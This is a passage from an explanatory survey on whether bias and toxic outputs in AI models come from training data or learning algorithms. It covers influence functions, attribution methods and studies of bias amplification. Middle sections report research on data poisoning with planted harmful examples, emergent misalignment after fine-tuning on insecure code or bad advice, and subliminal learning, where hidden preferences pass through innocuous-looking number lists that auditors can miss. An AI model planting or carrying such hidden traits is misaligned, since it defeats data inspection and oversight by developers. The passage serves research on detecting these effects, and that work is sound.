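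$$\mathcal I(z)=-\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Removing an example is the same as giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$, so the predicted change in the output is $-\mathcal I(z)/n$.

An invented toxicity scorer with one parameter shows how this works. If a comment mentions a certain group $x$ times, the scorer gives it a toxicity of $\theta x$. Its developer fits $\theta$ to four comments, each with an annotator rating $y$ from 0 to 10, using the loss $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$. The best fit is $\hat\theta=\sum xy/\sum x^2=20/10=2$, so a harmless comment that mentions the group once gets a toxicity of 2. The curvature is the average of $x^2$, which is 2.5, the test gradient is 1, and each training gradient is $x(\hat\theta x-y)$.

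| Comment | Mentions $x$ | Rating $y$ | Training gradient | Influence | Predicted change if removed | Actual change after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | −1.6 | +0.40 | +0.67 |
| D | 2 | 7 | −6 | +2.4 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

Comment D contributed most to the toxic output. The method ranks the comments correctly but underestimates the changes from removing them, because removing a quarter of the data is more than a slight reweighting. With 100 copies of each comment, the predicted change from removing one copy of D would be within 1% of the actual change.

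Removing Comment B changes nothing, even though it looks like the obvious source. It mentions the group once, as the harmless comment does, and has the same rating as the scorer's output.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Koh and Liang confirmed that the predictions closely matched real retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, which meets these conditions. Large neural networks don't meet them, and their curvature matrices are far too big to compute, since a model with a billion parameters would need one with a billion rows and columns. Researchers therefore use approximations, which can be poor. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed random 1% samples from the training data of an image classifier and retrained it. The predictions of existing methods had a correlation of only 0.25 with the actual results,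 and for a language model with two billion parameters they were no better than guesses.

### Newspaper articles and a gender stereotype

The method has worked well on word embeddings. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) applied it to GloVe, which produced the embeddings that Caliskan and colleagues studied. They trained embeddings on about 1.4 million New York Times articles and, separately, on 29,344 Simple English Wikipedia articles. To measure bias, they calculated how much closer science words were to male words than to female words, and compared this with the same figure for arts words. To make the calculation feasible, they treated some of GloVe's parameters as constants, which breaks the huge curvature matrix into one small block per word.

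The researchers then removed the articles their method had picked out and trained new embeddings. Because the measured bias varies from run to run, they trained five embeddings on each reduced corpus, with different random seeds. Across both corpora and two measures of bias, the predicted changes in bias correlated almost perfectly with the actual changes ($r^2$ of at least 0.985). Removing a set of articles chosen by the method changed the bias significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for random sets. In the Wikipedia corpus, removing the ten articles the method ranked highest cut the gender bias by 40%. Removing the top ten from a simpler ranking, based on counts of which words occur together, cut it by only 4%.

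The effects of most of the influential newspaper articles made sense. Obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men, increased the bias. An article about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy reduced it, but so did several reports about hormone therapy, which have little to do with women in science.

Removing 1,000 articles, 0.07% of the newspaper corpus, reversed the measured bias. This doesn't show that those articles contained the newspaper's sexism, because articles that increased the measure had been offsetting others that reduced it, and removing a few from one side could reverse the result. The measure also averages over short word lists, and a few articles can greatly change the vector of a rare word. Brunet and colleagues noticed that many of the most influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest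 words in their lists, so to some extent they had found the articles that matter to this particular test.

However, removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe, less than 1% of the corpus, also lowered the bias of word2vec embeddings from 1.35 to 0.11. An effect that appears with two learning algorithms is better evidence that the data are responsible than an effect found with only one.

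### Cheaper methods and how far they agree

For large language models, researchers often save computation by dropping the curvature matrix and directly comparing the gradients of the output and the training example. Other methods don't use parameter gradients. Some compare the model's activations on the two texts, some compare embeddings of the texts from a separate model, and others count the words the texts share. All three approaches assume that similar examples are influential, but comment B in the toy scorer was similar and not influential.

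*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes RepT, a method that combines internal representations with gradients. For each example, RepT records the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the direction in which the state at the start of the response would have to change to produce the given answer. It gives the highest scores to the training examples whose records most resemble that of the harmful output.

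The researchers tested RepT on three language models by mixing 250 harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary ones and fine-tuning the models on the mixture. After training on ordinary examples alone, the models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 11.4% of harmful requests. With the harmful examples added, the rate was at least 99% for all three. The table shows the percentage of each method's 100 highest-ranked examples that were harmful. Choosing examples at random would score 5%. LESS, the best of the six rival methods, compares gradients.

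| Method | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepT | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100% |
| LESS | 42.5% | 55.6% | 45.3% |
| Influence function | 5.6% | 9.8% | 22.5% |

RepT also took 22 minutes on Llama 2, while the influence function took 20 hours. But these scores measure how well a method finds planted examples, not how much each example affected the output. A classifier that recognised harmful requests might score equally well without tracing anything. The comparison could not show whether one would, because all six of the other methods were gradient methods.

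Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, made a similar test harder. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones, then repeated the test with a harmless set that included safe replies to toxic prompts. The attribution methods they tried, which did not include RepT, did substantially worse at finding the unsafe examples when those safe replies were present. A developer who relied on these methods might delete the examples that teach a model to refuse. On some of DATE-LM's tasks, simple classifiers matched or beat the attribution methods.

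The choice of method can change which documents an output is traced to. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families: gradients, internal representations, text embeddings and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models, with up to eight billion parameters, on five tasks, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. They then applied every method to 1,000 documents for each combination of model and task.

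Rankings from gradient methods and text embeddings were almost uncorrelated. In an easier test, the researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy, which would be 50% by chance, was consistently above 75% only for methods from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and text embeddings. Some of the disagreement had mundane causes. For example, word-overlap methods often matched documents because they contained the same standard instructions.

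Schoenegger and Roth did not test which methods were right, and a method can be accurate even if the others disagree with it. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data. A list of "responsible" documents is therefore weak evidence in a dispute over a toxic output unless someone has removed those documents and retrained the model.

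### An average run or the run that happened

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that examples a model meets late in training have a larger effect on it, so an example's influence depends on the order of the data. Even with unlimited computing power, a researcher would have to choose between two ways of measuring that influence. One is to shuffle the data, retrain many times with and without the example, and take the average difference. The other is to keep the starting weights and data order of the actual run and work out what that one model would have been like without the example. Biderman and colleagues complain that published work often confuses the two.

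Suppose a hateful document appeared near the end of a chatbot's training and raised the chatbot's rate of insults by 3 percentage points. Averaged over many random orderings of the training data, the same document might raise the rate by only half a point. Both figures are correct, but the average is more useful to a developer deciding what to put in the next corpus. Someone investigating an insult from the existing chatbot needs the figure for the training run that produced that chatbot.

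Ilyas and Engstrom express the difference mathematically. Let $f$ be the output after a training run with a random seed, and $\hat f$ the output that an attribution method predicts. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat f-f)^2\bigr]=\bigl(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f).$$

A better method can reduce the first term but not the second, which comes from chance in training. If a chatbot insults a group when trained with one random seed but not with another, and the data and labels are the same both times, the data and labels can't explain the difference.

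Fixing the seed makes the second term zero. MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, fixes the seed and then computes how slightly changing each example's weight would affect the output, following the change through every step of training. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the calculation takes about as much computation as training. On the same tests on which the older methods did poorly, MAGIC's predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.96 for the image classifier and 0.97 for the language model. MAGIC requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, so developers would have to modify many standard procedures to use it. A researcher can estimate the average influence by repeating the calculation with different seeds.

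### Hostility from data without hostile text

Simply reading the training data can fail to reveal the cause of a toxic output, as two recent discoveries show.

The first is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in general. In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned language models on computer code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to code. Secure code did not have this effect, nor did the insecure code when the prompts presented it as educational.

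Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used attribution to look for the training examples responsible for a model's misaligned answers. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Another language model rated OLMo's answers to 44 questions, such as what it thought about women and men, or what to do about a child who may have swallowed a battery. More than 95% of the answers were rated acceptable before the fine-tuning, and about 45% were rated misaligned afterwards. Because dangerous advice also counted as misaligned, and the model did worst on questions about safety, the 45% is not a rate of hostility towards groups.

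The researchers next removed a fifth of the examples, chosen in different ways, and retrained the model 12 times for each choice. For comparison, they used WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random fifth | About 45% |
| Most influential fifth | About 40% |
| Least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
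| Least harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

So the influence scores carried information that reading the examples for harmfulness missed. But no small set of examples was responsible, since the model was still misaligned 40% of the time when trained without the most influential fifth. A random 5% of the examples was enough to produce slightly more misalignment than the full set. When so many examples are interchangeable, removing any one of them makes almost no difference, even though together they cause the whole effect. An attribution method that correctly predicts the result of removing one example would then give nearly every example a score close to zero.

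*Concept Influence* (2026) also reports that, in other data sets, some examples in a harmful category produced worse models than others. The reason is still unclear. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but choosing examples by these ratings changed the model's behaviour less than choosing them by influence. The most influential examples also differed between models, and for the career advice, two models' influence scores were sometimes negatively correlated.

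Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried to make the influence of training examples easier to interpret by linking them to features inside a Llama model that predict whether it will refuse a request. One feature, which activates on requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups, predicted that the model would comply. But together the features explained only a little of the model's behaviour. They correctly predicted its response to harmful requests 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common response.

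Replacing the bad advice in the fine-tuning data with good advice prevents emergent misalignment, so the data are a cause. The training algorithm is also a cause, because changing it can limit the effect. Paulo and colleagues cite work that added a term to the loss to penalise a model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. The model then learned to give the bad advice without becoming misaligned more broadly, though another study found that no such defence worked perfectly. A popular explanation is that earlier training had already given the model a representation of a malicious character, which the bad advice strengthened. If that is right, the hostility comes from data in the pretraining corpus rather than from the fine-tuning examples, which an investigator would read first.

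### Numbers that carry a preference

In the second discovery, subliminal learning, even an expert reader would find nothing suspicious in the training data. Alex Cloud and co-authors introduced the experiment in 2025. They instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any reply that contains anything else. A "student", a copy of the same model without the instructions, then trains on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the teacher's.

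Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, show how much this depends on the training method. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's original weights $W_0$ and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. The researchers varied the rank while training student models on 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before this training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

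| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing text that here gave the model its name. At LoRA rank 32, students trained with a prompt naming them Qwen mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the same prompt, but in 19.9% under a prompt naming them ChatGPT. An auditor who tested the student under a different prompt could easily miss most of the preference.

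The paper's title may be too strong. Cloud and co-authors reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models, but outsiders cannot check whether LoRA is responsible there because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Nief and colleagues also tested only harmless preferences, for animals, trees and bands, so their results do not show how easily a prejudice would pass through numbers.

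Methods based on word overlap or the meaning of texts find nothing here, because the numbers never mention wolves. Nief and colleagues cite a study that nevertheless located the signal in the digits where the teacher's prediction differs from the student's, and eliminated the effect by leaving those digits out of training.

If a teacher had picked up a prejudice from human writing and passed it to a student in this way, the prejudice would be a social bias, because it began in society and reached the student through data. It would also be an algorithmic bias in the narrow sense, because a different rank would have removed it without any change to the numbers. Saying that the data caused it would be true but misleading, because it would suggest that someone could have spotted the prejudice by inspecting the data.

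## When the learning algorithm amplifies or adds to what is in the data

If a model only copied its training data, a stereotype would be exactly as common in its output as in that data. Bias amplification is a skew in the output that is larger than the matching skew in the training data, and researchers often treat it as a sign that the algorithm is at fault. Suppose that women appear in $T$ per cent of the training images for some occupation and in $G$ per cent of the images that a model generates. The amplification, in percentage points, is

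$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|.$$

A positive value means the output is further from an even split than the data is. A model that perfectly reproduces a data set of 90% men scores zero.

The idea of amplification comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017). The researchers used photos of 212 activities to train a program to recognise what is happening in a photo and who is doing it. Women were 66% of the cooks in the training photos but 84% of the cooks the program reported in new photos, an amplification of 18 points. The average amplification across all the activities was 5 points, and it rose to 7.2 for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the training examples. If the new photos had the same mix as the training photos, as the researchers assumed, the program must have mistaken some male cooks for women.

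Zhao and colleagues then kept the trained model unchanged but selected its answers differently. They selected the answers for all the new photos together, aiming to keep the share of men in each activity within 5 percentage points of the share in the training data. This removed 40.5% of the amplification with almost no loss of accuracy. The amplification it removed was algorithmic in the narrow sense, because the data and labels stayed the same.

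### Captions that mention gender and prompts that don't

Amplification is harder to measure in an image generator, because a prompt such as "an engineer" has no correct gender and the researcher has to choose which training images to compare with the output. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, show how much the result depends on that choice. They studied Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator trained on a public collection of captioned web pictures. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts that didn't mention gender. They compared these with 500 training images whose captions named the occupation, and used a program to classify each face as a man's or a woman's. They left out occupations in which the majority gender switched between the training images and the output, because the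 formula would score a change from 60% women to 60% men as zero.

Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. This apparent amplification of 15 points disappears when the generated images are compared only with training images whose captions, like the prompts, didn't mention gender. Women made up 10% of the engineers in those images, and 40% where the caption did mention gender.

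People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the images of female mechanics had captions that mentioned gender, compared with 30% of the images of male mechanics. If a quarter of the mechanics were women, women would be 43% of the mechanics in captions that mention gender and only 13% in captions that do not. A model that copied its data perfectly would then draw a woman for 13% of the prompts that just say "mechanic", and someone who compared this with the overall 25% would wrongly conclude that the model had amplified the bias by 12 points.

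Seshadri and colleagues also selected the training captions that were worded most like the prompts. This removed differences in meaning as well as in gender. For example, many captions with the word "president" are about the head of a company or an association, but the model usually produces a head of state for that word.

| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
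|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those that do not mention gender | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Those worded most like the prompt that also do not mention gender | 4.35 |

About half of the final 4.35 points came from one of the four prompts. "A portrait photo of" someone in a given occupation still gave 8.72 points, while "A photo of the face of" someone in that occupation gave 1.11. Small changes in wording could reverse the skew. Portrait photos of an attorney mostly showed men, while photos of an attorney at work mostly showed women.

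To remove the mismatch altogether, the researchers used the training captions as prompts. The average amplification fell to 0.68 points, but this understates the model's tendency to amplify bias. Most of the captions state the person's gender, and the model followed such statements 98.4% of the time, which left little room for amplification. With captions that do not mention gender, the figure was 2.05 points. Both figures are small but significantly above zero. The remaining amplification can't be attributed to either the algorithm or the data, because Stable Diffusion processes its prompts with part of another model, CLIP, whose training data is not public.

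Most of the 12.57 points came from comparing the output with training captions that differ from the prompts. Leaving out the captions that mention gender removed about 4 points, and matching the rest of the wording as well removed about 4 more. But someone who types "engineer" still gets nine men for every woman, even if the model copied the captions that resemble the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what users type.

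Another way to avoid the mismatch is to study generators that take no prompts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained such generators on more than 200,000 photos of celebrities and on a collection of fashion pictures. They used the same classifier to label 10,000 generated images and a set of real ones. For attributes that are clearly present or absent, the frequency differed between real and generated images by an average of only 0.71 points for the celebrities and 0.98 for the fashion pictures. For attributes that lie on a spectrum, the average difference was at least 3.25 points for the celebrities and 4.73 for the fashion pictures. These larger differences depend heavily on the classifier, because when many images lie close to its dividing line between yes and no, a slight change in the images moves many of them across it.

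These results suggest that a generator by itself shifts its data very little. However, Zhang and colleagues measured how often each attribute appeared, not how often two appeared together. A generator could produce the right number of women and the right number of smiles and still show women smiling too often.

### Groups that are easier to recognise than the task

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created an artificial bias so that they could control its strength. They used collections of small pictures, such as pictures of clothing, and randomly assigned half of the classes to a positive category and half to a negative one. They then made two groups by inverting a share $\tfrac12-\epsilon$ of the positive pictures and $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ of the negative ones, a change that is easy for a network to detect. At $\epsilon=0$, inversion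 is unrelated to the category, and at $\epsilon=\tfrac12$ it determines the category.

With $\epsilon=0.3$, for example, 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones are inverted. A classifier that ignored what the pictures show and called every inverted one negative and the rest positive would be right 80% of the time. It would label 0% of the inverted pictures and 100% of the others positive, when the true rates are 20% and 80%. By Hall and colleagues' measure, which compares each group's predicted rates with its true ones, that is an amplification of 20 points.

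Early in training, the networks came close to using this shortcut. They quickly became accurate on pictures whose group matched the usual category and did very badly on the rest. As they learned to recognise the objects, the amplification declined, though it rose slightly again at the end of training.

To check that ease of recognition was the reason, the researchers swapped the roles, so that the network classified pictures as inverted or not and the object in each picture determined its group. Early in training, the networks reduced the bias instead of amplifying it. In another test, the researchers blended two photos into each picture, one showing the category and the other the group. The networks reduced the bias when the group photo was faint, and amplified it only when the group photo was clearly more visible than the category photo.

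A toxicity scorer may well be trained under the conditions that produce amplification. Recognising a dialect from its spelling and grammar is easier than judging whether a comment is abusive, so a scorer could learn to rely on dialect. This would fit the 2019 finding by Maarten Sap and co-authors that a classifier often flagged tweets in African American English that raters had not found offensive, but that study did not test the explanation.

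Amplification also depended on the size of the network, and was lowest at intermediate sizes. Small networks amplified the bias because they could learn little beyond the easy signal. Very large ones also amplified it somewhat, perhaps because they had room to learn both signals and used the group to become more confident. When Hall and colleagues varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, accuracy was highest at $1.9\times10^{-4}$ and amplification was lowest at $5.2\times10^{-4}$. A developer may therefore have to give up some accuracy to minimise amplification.

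The link with overconfidence is weaker. A classifier is overconfident if, say, fewer than 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Among large networks, overconfidence and amplification rose together, but among small ones, amplification fell as overconfidence rose. Shrinking the training set made the networks steadily more overconfident, while amplification first rose and then fell. Because the two so often moved in opposite directions, overconfidence can't be the general cause of amplification.

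All of these experiments used pictures, two categories and two artificial groups. They show that an algorithm can amplify a bias under known conditions, but the amount of amplification would differ for real groups and for text.

### Weak clues that point one way

An algorithm can also produce skewed predictions when the two classes are equally common in the data. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, measured how much more often a classifier predicts a class than that class occurs in the data. They divided this excess into a part that a developer can't remove without losing accuracy and a part that comes from how the classifier learns.

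The unavoidable part arises when the classes are hard to tell apart. Suppose a share $p$ of the examples belongs to class 1, and that the measurements for each class follow a bell curve, with the two centres $D$ standard deviations apart. The most accurate possible classifier then predicts class 1 with probability

$$1-(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta+\tfrac{D}{2}\right)-p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta-\tfrac{D}{2}\right),\qquad \beta=-\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

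where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. If class 1 makes up 75% of the examples, the formula gives the following results.

| Distance between the classes ($D$) | Share of predictions that are class 1 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 75.9% |
| 2 | 78.6% |
| 1 | 89.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% |

When the measurements carry little information about the class, the classifier does best by nearly always guessing the more common class. The skew disappears if $p$ is one half, whatever the distance.

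When classes are balanced, any systematic skew must have another cause. Leino and colleagues traced one such skew to gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. When training data is scarce, gradient descent gives too much weight to features that are only slightly informative. This does no harm if equal numbers of these features point to each class, but if most point to the same class, their exaggerated weights add up and the classifier predicts that class too often.

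The researchers demonstrated this with artificial data in which the classes were exactly balanced. Each class had one informative feature, and another 1,000 weak features all pointed to class 1. The trained classifier predicted class 1 about 74% of the time. More training data reduced the skew, as did some other training methods. The researchers also tested two other kinds of classifier. Logistic regression was less skewed when they trained it with L-BFGS, and a support vector machine was skewed when they trained it with gradient descent but showed little skew with a different method. These comparisons of training methods hold the data fixed and change the algorithm, as the narrow sense of algorithmic bias requires.

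Leino and colleagues also proposed a remedy: deleting the weak features after training. They tested it on a neural network that predicted whether raters had labelled celebrities "attractive". The label applied to about half the photos, but the network's predictions were skewed by 7.7 points. Deleting the weak features from its last layer cut the skew to 0.2 points and slightly raised accuracy, from 79.6% to 79.9%. This result is better evidence for the remedy than for the explanation, because the network's features were almost evenly split between the two classes. On a colon cancer data set, the remedy reduced the skew only from 23.1 points to 22.6.

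Their measure does not take demographic groups into account. A filter that flags too many comments as abusive scores badly on it even if its mistakes affect every group equally. The mechanism would produce a bias against a group if many ordinary words in that group's dialect weakly predicted the label "offensive" in the training data.

### One trained model with different output settings

The examples so far involve training. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, changed the skew of image generators without retraining them. They studied diffusion models, the type that includes Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. A program called a sampler carries out these steps, and the user can change its settings.

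One setting is the guidance scale $w$, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt. At each step, the model estimates how to change the noisy image with the prompt ($s_{\text{prompt}}$) and without it ($s_{\text{none}}$), and the sampler uses

$$(1+w)\,s_{\text{prompt}}-w\,s_{\text{none}}.$$

A larger $w$ exaggerates the prompt's effect on the image, which makes images clearer but less varied. Roos and colleagues suspected that it also pulls them towards the average image for the prompt, which usually fits the stereotype. They tested this on models trained on handwritten digits, with a background colour that matched the digit in a known share of the images. The same trained model reduced the bias at low $w$, where matches were less common in the output than in the training data, and amplified it at high $w$, where they were more common.

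The number of steps had a similar effect. The researchers gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and increased the number of steps. The share of images that showed men varied between 94.9% and 98.7%, so women appeared about four times as often at one extreme as at the other. A score for image quality stopped improving after relatively few steps, but the skew kept growing. A developer could therefore use fewer steps and get more women with little loss of quality, although women would still be underrepresented at about 5% of lawyers. This result shows that the sampler changes the skew, but not whether Stable Diffusion amplifies it, because the researchers did not measure how many lawyers in the training data were women.

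It is unclear why extra steps matter. Roos and colleagues suggest that taking only a few steps causes numerical errors, which push some images towards rarer results. They also suggest that random noise added during sampling tends to move images onto the more common, stereotyped paths. The second explanation fits their experiments with digits, where the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added noise. It can't explain the result with lawyers, because the sampler in that experiment added no noise.

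The output rule also matters for PULSE, which behaves as though it always picks the most likely face. Jalal and colleagues explain why posterior sampling, which draws one of the plausible faces at random, avoids adding a skew. Suppose a blurred picture has a probability $q$ of showing a cat and $1-q$ of showing a dog. The probability that it shows a cat and posterior sampling draws a dog is $q(1-q)$, and the probability of the reverse error is the same. The errors cancel out, so the output contains as many cats as the input.

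The same reasoning works for any groups, and the program doesn't have to know what the groups are. This is useful for race, where people disagree about where one group ends and another begins. A user who gets a face that doesn't represent them can also run the program again and may get a different one. Running it again wouldn't help if the program always picked the most likely face.

If cats are a fifth of the animals, however, equal numbers of errors give cats four times the error rate of dogs. Jalal and colleagues show that a developer can equalise the rates for two groups by rebalancing the data so that each group makes up half of it, then using posterior sampling. This changes both the data and the algorithm, and the developer has to choose the groups in advance.

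### Training on a model's own output

Developers train new language models on web text, which increasingly includes text written by other models. Any skew a model adds can then become part of the next model's training data. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether the skew grows as this process repeats. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies, trained on those, and repeated the process for five rounds.

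The model either continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography or wrote a whole biography after seeing three human examples. Some runs continued training the model from the previous round, while others went back to the same starting model in each round and trained it on the latest biographies.

After each round, the model read human-written biographies and chose between the person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. The table shows the typical difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between men and women in the same profession. Round 0 is the model after its first training on human biographies. The comparison run, which trained only on human text, had one fewer round.

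| Training text and starting point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Continuations, previous model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continuations, same starting model | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies, previous model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Whole biographies, same starting model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

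The comparison run is important because repeated training on so little text damages a model even when the text is human-written. The model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 42.1% to 34.6% after four further rounds on human text and to 33.8% after four rounds on its own continuations. But the gap between men and women grew only in the runs that used the model's own text, so general damage does not explain the growth.

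As the previous model was trained further on whole biographies, the gap rose and then fell almost to its starting level. The fall was probably not an improvement, because a model that makes more mistakes about everybody can have a smaller gap. By then the model scored 24.6% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve, and its accuracy at recognising professions had dropped from 80.1% to 71.7%.

Some stereotypes grew a great deal in the run with continuations and the previous model. The accuracy gap in favour of female nurses rose from 9 to 43 points, and the gap in favour of male attorneys from 21 to 49. The gaps for other professions fluctuated too much to show a trend. The gap in favour of male physicians, for example, fell from 44 points in the fourth round to 12 in the fifth. A separate test, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to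 its opposite, showed no steady increase either. There is therefore fairly good evidence that training on a model's own text widened the gap, but only poor evidence that the gap grows with every round.

This process makes it harder to separate bias in the data from bias added by the algorithm. The original human biographies never changed, and the extra skew arose when a model turned them into new text. But an investigator who looked only at the fifth model would find biased training data and could correctly say that replacing it would help.

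### Mirrors or amplifiers

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that models usually exaggerate the biases of their training data and of the people who wrote it, that models also develop biases found nowhere in the data, and that many biases are growing with each generation of models. They reject the view that models merely mirror their data, which LeCun expressed briefly in his first tweet about PULSE. People who hold that view usually conclude that developers should clean the data.

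The evidence they cite for exaggeration mostly compares models with something other than their training data. Federico Bianchi and co-authors, for example, found that Stable Diffusion's images were more stereotyped than real-world statistics. Roos and colleagues point out that this kind of comparison can't show whether the model amplified its data or copied data that was already skewed. Other studies compare models with human participants, and one found that language models' stereotypes about speakers of African American English were more negative than the ones people openly state today. But training corpora also contain old books and anonymous posts, whose authors were less guarded than study participants, so a model could be more prejudiced than the participants without being more prejudiced than its corpus.

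Marin-Llobet and colleagues have better evidence that models can add biases. In one experiment they cite, language models repeatedly had to select candidates from groups that the researchers had made up. The groups were equally good, but the models came to favour some of them. Because the groups were invented, the training data can't have contained a prejudice against them. A model might choose someone from group A, get a good result and keep choosing from A, so it never gets evidence that group B is just as good. The model may have learned to settle too early from human writing, but deleting hostile text about the groups could not have prevented the resulting bias.

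We can learn little about the source of bias from its growth between model generations, because new models differ from old ones in their data, size and post-training, and any of these could be responsible.

A model's skew depends on more than its data. Leino and colleagues got different skews from the same data by changing the training method, and Roos and colleagues got different skews from the same trained model by changing the sampler. But models do not always amplify bias. Hall and colleagues' networks reduced a bias when the group was hard to recognise, Roos and colleagues' models reduced one at low guidance, and most of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification of occupational stereotypes disappeared once Seshadri and colleagues compared it with the right captions. Finding out whether a particular system amplifies a particular bias requires measuring it with the prompts and settings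 that people use.

Cleaning the data can still work when an algorithm amplifies bias. In Hall and colleagues' experiments, there was no bias for the networks to amplify when group and category were unrelated in the training set. But in Leino and colleagues' artificial data, the classes were already balanced, so a developer who checked only that balance would have found nothing to clean.

### Choosing the data to get a chosen output

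A full understanding of amplification would let a developer work backwards from the desired output to the data needed to produce it, which Biderman and colleagues pose as an open problem. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession in the same proportion as in US labour statistics. Studies of amplification show that matching those proportions in the training images is not enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that reliably gives the desired result.

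In Leino and colleagues' simple setting, a developer can solve the formula backwards to find the share of class 1 training data that gives the most accurate classifier a chosen share of class 1 predictions. For 75% of predictions to be class 1, about 65% of the training data must be class 1 if the classes are one standard deviation apart, and about 58% if they are half a standard deviation apart. The share needed depends on how easily the classifier can tell the classes apart, so even in this setting no single correction works for every profession.

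If an image generator sampled exactly from the posterior, its outputs would match the proportions in the training data. The developer could then reach a target share by giving the training data that same share, provided that users' prompts meant the same as the training captions. In practice, captions mention gender selectively, guidance pushes images towards the typical case, and the number of sampling steps also changes the result.

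Developers can avoid the problem by changing the prompts instead. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Developers can get almost any proportion they want this way, since image generators usually follow an explicit statement of gender. Biderman and colleagues object that it leaves the underlying bias in place. The model's response to "CEO" alone stays the same.

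## Pretraining, post-training and instructions: at which stage the pattern enters

Developers train a chatbot in stages and can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. A researcher who runs the same bias test on every checkpoint can see when a bias appeared. If a stereotype is already present at the end of pretraining, the instructions and preference labels used in post-training can't have introduced it, because the model had not yet been trained on them.

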